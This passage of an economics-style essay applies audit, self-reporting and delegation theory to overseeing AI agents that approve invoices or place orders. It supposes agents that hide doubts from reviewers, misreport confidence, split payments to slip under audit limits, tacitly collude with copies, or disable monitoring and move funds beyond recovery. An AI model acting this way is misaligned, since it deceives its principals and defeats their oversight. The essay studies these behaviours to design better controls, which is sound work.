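The q in the condition is the chance that the auditor discovers the hidden doubt, which may be much lower than the chance of an audit. Seven in ten of the doubtful payments are correct, and an auditor who checks only for wrong payments will approve those. The company would then have to audit 16 percent of payments to deter a gain of 1. Even auditing every payment wouldn't deter a gain of 50, although it would prevent the wrong payments.

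*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives nearly the same condition for an AI agent that submits proposals, with an extra term for the work of preparing a report. If a misleading report takes more work than an honest one, a lower detection rate is enough. (The printed formula has the sign of this term the wrong way round.)

### Aiming audits at large cases

In the yearly caseload described earlier, the selective agent pays 905 invoices without escalating them, including five doubtful ones with stakes of 50. If the company audits a random 5 percent, or about 45 invoices, its chance of picking at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent.

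| Payments the company audits | Chance of picking at least one of the five | Expected cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12,950 |
| A random 5 percent | 23% | 12,800 |
| The five with the highest stakes | 100% | 5,500 |

Auditing the five largest invoices costs 50 and achieves as much as honest escalation would. Real companies would need more audits because many of their large invoices are sound. But at stakes of 50, a check is worth its cost whenever the chance of a wrong payment is above 0.2 percent.

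If the invoices didn't show the amounts and the company had to ask the agent which cases were important, the agent could call the five large ones minor. To deter this, the company would have to audit each unescalated payment with 71 percent probability, at a total cost of about 8,700, compared with 10,000 for reviewing everything.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which an agent reports how much each of several factors influenced its answer. When the chance of an audit depended on the agent's report, a simulated agent that maximised its score reported no influence for 36.9 percent of the factors. It reported every factor truthfully when the audits didn't depend on its report. Under a mixed rule with a 10 percent minimum audit rate that the agent couldn't affect, about 98 percent of its reporting was truthful.

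Successful audits also give the company a reason to stop auditing. Once the agent escalates everything doubtful, auditing one of the remaining small invoices costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of only 5. A company that judges each audit by what it finds will stop auditing small invoices, and the agent can start concealing again. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) argues that people who each adapt sensibly to their own experience with AI can collectively reach a bad equilibrium of this kind. Audits of large invoices are easier to sustain because they usually pay for themselves.

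### Making it cheap to come forward

An agent that has already made a bad payment can still admit it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how large the penalty for an admission should be. In their model, people can gain by doing something harmful, such as releasing a pollutant. Those who report themselves pay a sanction r and aren't examined. An authority examines everyone else with probability p and imposes a larger sanction s on anyone it finds responsible. People report themselves as long as r is no more than the expected sanction, ps.

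If the penalty for confessing, r, equals the probability of detection times the full sanction, ps, offenders expect to pay the same amount either way, so their incentive to avoid harm is unchanged. But the authority no longer has to examine people who confess, and those people no longer risk the full sanction. If the company would discover a bad payment 20 percent of the time and impose a penalty of 20, the agent should pay at most 4 for admitting it. The less likely discovery is, the larger the discount for confessing has to be. Kaplow and Shavell think actual discounts are often too small, and they suggest that employers could use the same approach with staff who admit to pilfering.

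Escalation comes before anything has gone wrong, so the company has no harm to deter by penalizing it. Even an irritated reply from the reviewer could lead an agent to conceal its doubts. With a 5 percent audit rate and a penalty of 20 for concealment, an agent that would gain 1 by concealing a doubt expects a net loss of only 0.05 from trying. If it would lose more than that by escalating, it will conceal the doubt.

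Kaplow and Shavell also consider harmful acts of different sizes. In the best scheme, the authority most often examines people who report no harm, and never examines those who report the worst act. It sometimes examines people who admit to a minor act, in case they are hiding a worse one. This is useful against selective escalation, because an agent wouldn't escape audits by making many small admissions.

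Some people still don't come forward under this approach, because they underestimate the chance of discovery, don't know they have done harm, or know that discovery is unlikely in their case, as a selective agent might. The model assumes that the largest possible sanction is at least as great as the harm. Without that assumption, examining everyone can be the best policy. The audit condition implies something close to this for an agent with little to lose.

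### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors sometimes accuse honest agents. In Kaplow and Shavell's ideal scheme, everyone the authority punishes for a false report is innocent, because the guilty have all confessed already.

Language models may be prone to this error when they act as auditors. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether models could tell from a verified record if a reporter was honest. Three large models reliably caught liars but sometimes convicted honest reporters. Their verdicts on honest reporters depended on irrelevant details, such as which answer letter stood for "honest". The models had to answer immediately, so they might do better if allowed to reason first.

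False accusations do the most harm at the high audit rates that large cases require. Suppose the company audits 71 percent of payments and wrongly accuses an honest agent in one audit out of ten. The honest agent then faces an expected penalty of about 1.4 for every payment it makes alone, and might escalate routine invoices to avoid audits.

Examining accusations also takes reviewers' time. According to *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), when an AI flags possible violations and human reviewers are scarce, its false alarm rate matters as much as how many violations it detects.

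### Penalties that depend on the claim

A company can also base the penalty on what the agent claimed. Sizova (2021) designs such a scheme for bank regulators in *Banks' Next Top Model*. A bank makes an investment of size 1 and knows the probability, w, that the investment will fail. It reports a probability of failure to the regulator, who uses the report to set K, the capital the bank must put up in advance, and T, a penalty the bank pays only if the investment fails. A bank that cares only about its average cost wants to minimize K + wT.

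Reporting slightly less risk lowers K. For the truth to be the bank's best report, T has to rise by just enough to cancel the saving:

fall in K = w × rise in T

In one of Sizova's numerical examples, this gives the following schedule:

| Reported chance of failure | Capital required (K) | Penalty after a failure (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
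| 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A bank whose true chance of failure is 0.44 could save 0.16 in capital by reporting 0.25, but its expected penalty would rise by more than 0.22. A bank whose true chance is 0.25 would save about 0.13 in expected penalties by reporting 0.44 but need 0.16 more capital, so both banks do best by telling the truth. An invoice company could use the same design by reviewing an agent's payment less closely when the agent claims 95 percent confidence, but charging it more if the payment goes wrong.

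The scheme is limited by what a bank can pay. Above a risk of about 0.47, the regulator can no longer raise the capital requirement and still collect the penalty, so all banks above that level face the same terms. The regulator also has to know how risk-averse the bank is. For a moderately risk-averse bank, a penalty of only 0.58 is enough at a risk of 0.25, but the terms are the same for all risks above 0.33.

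Sizova finds that real penalties fall well short of this design. In a sample of 19 large banks from 2002 to 2016, the average penalty added 0.09 to a capital multiplier of 3, and seven banks never incurred one. Newer international rules halve the penalties. For each additional loss in the previous year that exceeded its own estimate, a bank was only about 3 percentage points more likely to adopt a stricter risk model. Banks that adopted stricter models had nearly three times as many of these losses in the same quarter, which Sizova takes as a sign that the new models were worse. But banks may also tighten their models when trading is already going badly, so this evidence is less clear.

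### Evidence the principal can check

An auditor can check whether the bank account on an invoice matches the one in the contract, but can't use a single payment to check the statement "I am 95 percent sure." *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies MixTalk, a game in which one language model, the sender, makes both kinds of claim to another, the receiver. The sender might be applying for a job, filing an insurance claim or selling a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts and chooses which to state, truthfully or not. The receiver can verify only half of these facts and can make only a few checks. If a check contradicts a claim, the sender incurs a penalty.

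Mahmud and colleagues varied the verification rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. Without any checks, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver could see the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver judged the facts best under full verification and worst with none, so checking helped even though Grok adapted.

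In theory, receivers should be able to tell when a sender is withholding weak evidence. If senders with the best evidence always show it, receivers can infer that silent senders have weaker evidence. Those with the next best evidence then want to show theirs, and so on, until only senders with the worst evidence stay silent. But if honest senders sometimes lack evidence, or find it costly to provide, receivers can't be sure why a sender is silent.

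Selective escalation is a form of omission, so checking only what the agent chooses to say won't expose it. The company could instead list the facts it wants for every payment, such as a matching bank account and a confirmed delivery, and review any payment with an item missing. The agent could still hide doubts about anything the list doesn't cover.

### Asking more than one agent

A principal that can't verify a report might compare it with another agent's. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) consider a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions, and letting them rebut each other can bring out the whole truth. If they are biased in the same direction, consulting both never helps. So a company whose first agent is too eager to pay invoices without asking should get its second opinion from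 one that is too cautious.

Suppose instead that two agents who know p report at the same time, and the company threatens to review both if they disagree. Neither gains by lying if the other is honest, so honesty can be an equilibrium. Battaglini argues in a 1999 working paper that such equilibria are fragile when the agents report on a single quantity. If agents occasionally make honest mistakes, a disagreement probably means that one of them was mistaken, and the company no longer has good reason to carry out the threat. The company wouldn't have this problem if it could commit to its response in advance.

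Better results are possible when the decision has two parts. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), Battaglini proves that two experts can usually reveal everything, however large their biases, if those biases point in different directions. Suppose the company has to decide how closely to review payments and how much to order from a supplier. One agent wants lighter reviews but doesn't care about the order, and the other wants a larger order but doesn't care about reviews. The company can ask the first agent about the order and the second about reviews. Neither has a reason to lie, as long as the company is right about what each agent wants.

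Copies of one AI system share its incentives, so they may give the same false report. If one system in ten would hide a certain doubt, two unrelated systems would both hide it one time in a hundred, but two copies of the same system would both hide it one time in ten.

Copies can do this without communicating, and even separate systems can settle into behaviour that suits them both. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had language models set prices for competing sellers, a task where models tend to drift towards high prices on their own. Giving an overseer a veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed too high under every form of oversight tested. The study concerns prices rather than confidence reports, but it gives a reason not to treat agreement between agents as proof of honesty.

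### What can an artificial agent lose?

A clerk can lose a bonus or a job, but it is less obvious what the penalty F in the audit condition would be for software, which has no salary. If F is zero, an audit only takes back the gain, so concealment is worth trying at any audit rate below 100 percent.

During training, the penalty can be a deduction from the model's score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this on a small language model trained to earn high scores from a reward model. They audited some answers by rescoring them with better models, and deducted points when the original score was much too high. They varied the audit rate and the size of the penalty but kept their product constant, so that simple economic theory would predict equal deterrence in each case.

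| Audit rate | Size of fine | Judges preferred the new answers to those from before this training |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the way a few very large fines can dominate each adjustment to the model during training.

They also tried auditing only suspicious answers, meaning those that two reward models scored very differently. Per audit, this worked about as well as auditing at random. The model showed slight signs of learning to keep its answers just below the audit threshold, although the difference from random audits could have been chance. Auditing invoices by size is less exposed to this problem because an agent can't change the amount a supplier has billed. If the agent can split a payment into smaller ones, though, the company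 should add them up before deciding what to audit.

Wang and colleagues also found that reward models scored answers from their own family of models slightly higher. But how well a reward model was trained mattered much more, so a company choosing an AI auditor should probably care more about its quality than about whether it comes from a different developer.

After training, the company can still take away an agent's permissions or replace it. This is a penalty only if the agent wants something that depends on its future work.

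The company can also choose a penalty that sets back the agent's goal. If an agent is favouring a supplier, the company could suspend that supplier whenever it catches the agent hiding a doubt. If the agent counts the suspension as a loss of 200, the audit rate needed to deter a gain of 50 falls from 71 to 20 percent. But the company has to know the agent's goal to choose this penalty, and the suspension may punish a supplier that did nothing wrong.

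### Acts that put the agent out of reach

After some acts, the principal has nothing left to take from the agent as a penalty. For example, the agent might transfer a company's entire cash reserve to an account from which nobody can recover it, or disable the system that would have caught the misconduct. Later audits can't deter such acts, however severe the stated penalty. The principal can rely only on checks made before the act, and on whatever the agent would lose if one of them caught it.

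Suppose the agent would gain 1,000 from the act but lose 20 if caught beforehand. To make the act unattractive, the company would have to catch more than 98 percent of attempts. If its auditors miss one concealed attempt in 20, they can't reach that rate even by checking every transfer. The company also can't find the right audit rate by trial and error, because the first failure may destroy everything it was trying to protect.

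## When should the principal set limits instead of relying on reports?

Scoring rules and audits are meant to make an agent's reports truthful. A principal can instead set in advance what the agent may do alone, so that less depends on its reports. In the standard theory, the principal is better off giving the agent discretion up to a cap when the agent's bias is small and known, and deciding without the agent when the bias is large.

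### Three ways to use what the agent knows

The uniform-quadratic model also fits an agent that chooses a quantity. Suppose the company's agent orders stock. The right order is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 units, and only the agent knows it. The agent always wants 120 units more than the right order, perhaps because the company blames it for empty shelves but not for unsold stock. In thousands of units, its bias b is 0.12. The company's loss is again the squared distance between the actual order and the right one.

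The company has three options:

- It can ask for a report and then place the order itself. The agent can credibly send only two messages, as in the earlier calculation, so the expected loss is 0.035.
- It can let the agent order whatever it likes. Every order is then 120 units too large, and the loss is b², or 0.0144.
- It can let the agent order any amount up to 1 − b, which is 880 units. The expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0121.

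Full discretion does better than reports here because a constant error of 120 units does less harm than not knowing what the agent knows. Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice as one between losing information and losing control. Dessein (2000) analysed this trade-off in the working paper *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, whose final version appeared in 2002. Its best-known result, as *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* states it, is that full discretion does better than cheap talk whenever cheap talk can convey any information.

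The table shows the company's expected loss at other levels of bias.

| Bias b | Report, then decide | Full discretion | Best cap | Orders the cap leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 92% |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | none |

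A company that ignored the agent and always ordered 500 units would lose 1/12, or about 0.0833. Giving the agent full discretion loses more than that once b exceeds about 0.29. At b = 0.5, the best cap is 500 units, and the agent wants at least that many even when the right order is zero. The agent therefore always orders 500, so the company may as well decide alone.

The agent also prefers the cap to sending reports when its bias is small. At b = 0.12, its expected loss is about 0.005 under the cap, compared with 0.050 when the company decides after hearing its report.

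Dessein's result has exceptions. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that communication can beat full discretion if the principal can limit how precise the expert's information is. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* reaches a similar conclusion for advice that passes through an intermediary with the opposite bias. But an intermediary doesn't beat the best cap in the uniform-quadratic model. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the loss under the best neutral mediator as b(1 − b)/3, which is still 0.035 at b = 0.12.

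### Why a cap works

The cap of 880 units changes the order only when the right order is above 760, which happens in 24 percent of cases. In those cases, the agent orders 880 units, the average right order, instead of between 880 and 1,120. This reduces the company's loss in those cases from 0.0144 to an average of 0.0048.

A cap of 800 would be too tight because it would bind whenever the right order was above 680, and the right order in those cases averages 840. A cap of 950 would be too loose because the right order averages only 915 when that cap binds. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general rule that the best cap is the decision the principal would make knowing only that the agent wanted to go at least that far.

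In 1977, Holmström posed the problem of which decisions a principal should permit an agent to make. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, solved it for uniformly distributed cases, and Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, extended the solution to many other distributions. They show that the best permitted set is a single interval when the principal's and agent's preferences are close enough.

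With a constant bias, Ball and Gao's condition for this is that larger orders don't become rare too quickly. For b = 0.12, the likelihood of an order must fall by no more than about 63 percent for every 120-unit increase in its size.

When cases cluster, a cap may not be the best limit. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the right decision is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent wants 0.1 more than that. If those decisions stand for orders of 400 and 900, a company that permitted only those two orders would get the right one every time, since an agent that wanted 500 would choose 400 over 900. The best cap would have an expected loss of 0.005.

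### Keeping the promise

The cap works only if the company accepts smaller orders without changing them. When the agent orders 620 units, the company can work out that 500 would have been right, and it will be tempted to cut the order. An agent that expects this will ask for more, and the two sides are back to cheap talk. Holmström observed that delegating a decision is equivalent to asking for information and promising to use it in a particular way, which is a promise that a principal who only listens to reports hasn't made.

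*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a company that can't make binding promises but deals with a long series of agents, who stop trusting it if it overrules one of them. With the numbers here, overruling an agent reduces the company's loss on that order by 0.0144 but raises its expected loss on every later order from 0.0121 to 0.0352. The company therefore keeps its word if each order matters to it at least 38 percent as much as the one before.

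The limit also has to be enforced. If an agent can place an order for 1,000 units, a written instruction to stop at 880 works only if the agent chooses to follow it. A purchasing system that rejects larger orders protects against this risk whatever the agent intends.

### Unknown bias and changing bias

Suppose the company doesn't know the bias, which is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.22. The average is still 0.12, but the expected loss under the best cap rises from 0.0121 to 0.0183 because large biases do disproportionate harm. The best cap falls to about 844 units, but leaving it at 880 would raise the loss only to 0.0185. Misjudging the agent's motives therefore does fairly little harm when the company uses a cap, unlike when it uses the compensation payments discussed earlier.

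The principal could also offer several sets of limits and let each agent choose one. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a single cap for everyone is better when the principal's losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error.

The company may also not know how often each kind of case will arise. For this situation, *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Among fixed rules, full discretion is optimal up to a bias of 0.5, and a single fixed decision is optimal beyond it. At b = 0.12, the cap of 880 has the same worst-case loss as full discretion, 0.0144, so the cap lowers the company's average loss without raising its worst-case loss.

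Choosing the limits at random can do better, because then no one kind of case is always handled badly. This reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 at b = 0.5, but barely reduces it at b = 0.12. The same random rule remains optimal if the company knows only the largest bias the agent could have.

When an agent's bias grows with the stakes, the principal should set tighter limits as the stakes rise. Jain and Roy consider a regional manager who wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. The best rule caps expansion based on a public forecast of demand, and removes all the manager's discretion if the forecast implies a bias of 0.5 or more. They find that a principal who sets limits benefits most from learning that the conflict is large, because this shows when to take discretion away.

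The model's losses are also bounded, so its averages don't account for rare acts that could ruin the company. Suppose the agent can reach a cash reserve of 10 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing this access in a given year. Removing the access is worthwhile if that costs less than 1,000 a year. The company can't learn the probability from the agent's record, since a year without theft would be almost as likely if the chance were one in 100. But it knows the size of the reserve, which is enough to justify a limit when the agent rarely needs the access.

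### Escalation rules that ignore confidence

Full discretion loses its advantage over reports when a decision has only two possible answers, such as whether to review an invoice. *Accept or Reject* finds that informative cheap talk and delegation lead to the same outcome when the principal has no information of its own. In the invoice example, an agent that prefers to act alone above a 0.85 chance of success costs the company 9.625 per invoice, whether the company relies on its reports or gives it full discretion. If the agent's cutoff is 0.6, full discretion costs 14, while reviewing everything costs 10.

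Limits help with escalation because the company can see some differences between cases without asking the agent. Alonso and Matouschek describe firms in which division managers may approve investments up to a certain size, and others in which they may decide on daily operations but not on projects that affect the firm's future. A company could similarly require approval for:

- any payment above 1,000, or any that takes a supplier's monthly total above 1,000
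- any action it can't undo, such as a transfer that the bank can't recall
- any change to suppliers' bank details, the agent's own permissions or the logs of its activity.

These rules apply regardless of the confidence the agent reports. The agent gets a review whether it reports 60 percent or 99.9 percent, so it can't avoid one by overstating its chances of success.

The rules can also work alongside voluntary escalation. The selective agent described earlier hides its doubts only when a wrong payment would cost more than 1,000. If the company reviews every payment with more than that at stake, it covers the cases where the agent would hide its doubts and can still use the agent's honest reports on the rest. With a limit of 2,000, the company would miss the doubts the agent hides when between 1,000 and 2,000 is at stake. The company is unlikely to know the agent's cutoff, though, so it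 has to choose the limit mainly from its own costs.

### The cost of needless reviews

Fixed rules send many sound cases for review. Suppose the company receives 200 large invoices a year, and a wrong payment on any of them would cost 5,000. The agent knows that 195 have a 99.9 percent chance of being right and that the other five have a 70 percent chance. A review still costs 10.

| Arrangement | Expected cost for the year |
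|---|---|
| An honest agent escalates the five doubtful invoices | 1,025 |
| The company reviews all 200 | 2,000 |
| A selective agent escalates none of them | 8,475 |

The rule costs 975 more than honest escalation would, but saves 6,475 if the agent is selective. Each review of a sound invoice costs 5, net of the small risk it removes, while each review of a doubtful invoice the agent would hide saves 1,490. The rule therefore saves money unless there are more than about 300 sound invoices for every doubtful one the agent would hide.

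A wrong payment on an ordinary invoice costs only 100, so catching a doubtful one saves just 20, while needlessly reviewing a routine one still wastes 5. A limit low enough to cover all ordinary invoices would therefore waste money unless the agent hid at least one doubtful invoice for every four routine ones. It might also tire the reviewers. If overwork made them miss one error in ten, the expected cost of reviewing the 200 large invoices would rise from 2,000 to about 2,850.

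### Who describes the case

An agent may be able to make a case appear to fall within its limits. The monthly total guards against split payments, but the agent could also claim that a backup makes a deletion reversible. The company should take the facts from a source the agent doesn't control. A bank can supply the amounts, and a separate system can confirm the backup. If nobody can confirm the backup, the company can treat the deletion as irreversible.

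The agent might also reach the same result in a way the rules don't mention. Instead of making a large payment, it could sign a contract that commits the company to many small ones. A list of forbidden actions will always miss some of these alternatives. In the delegation models, the principal lists what the agent may do and forbids everything else. A company that works this way will interrupt the agent more often when unfamiliar tasks come up, but it won't have to foresee every harmful action.

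### What happens to honest information

A fixed rule treats an honest agent's 99.9 percent the same as a dishonest agent's, which is why it costs 975 more than honest escalation in the example. But the company can still use the agent's report to guide the review. Once a review is certain, the agent can't avoid it by hiding a doubt, so it has less reason to conceal where the reviewer should look. This won't help much if the agent is favouring a supplier, because it will still want the reviewer to approve the payment.

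In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) finds that giving an agent control of one activity can improve its reports about another if the two activities complement each other. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

Limits may also discourage the agent from finding things out. Ball and Gao note that an agent with little control over a decision gains little from learning more about it. If learning takes effort, the best rule sometimes forbids the choice an uninformed agent would make. The ordering agent would choose 620 units if it hadn't checked what was needed, so a ban on orders close to 620 would give it a reason to check. Ball and Gao find that combining such a ban with a cap is optimal when the agent's bias is small.

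The company can compare the agent's reports on large invoices with its reviewers' findings, and might want to raise the limit if the reports were accurate. However, the agent had little to gain from misreporting while every large invoice went to a reviewer. A good record therefore shows that the agent can judge its chances of being right well, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent will report them honestly once reporting high confidence lets it avoid review.
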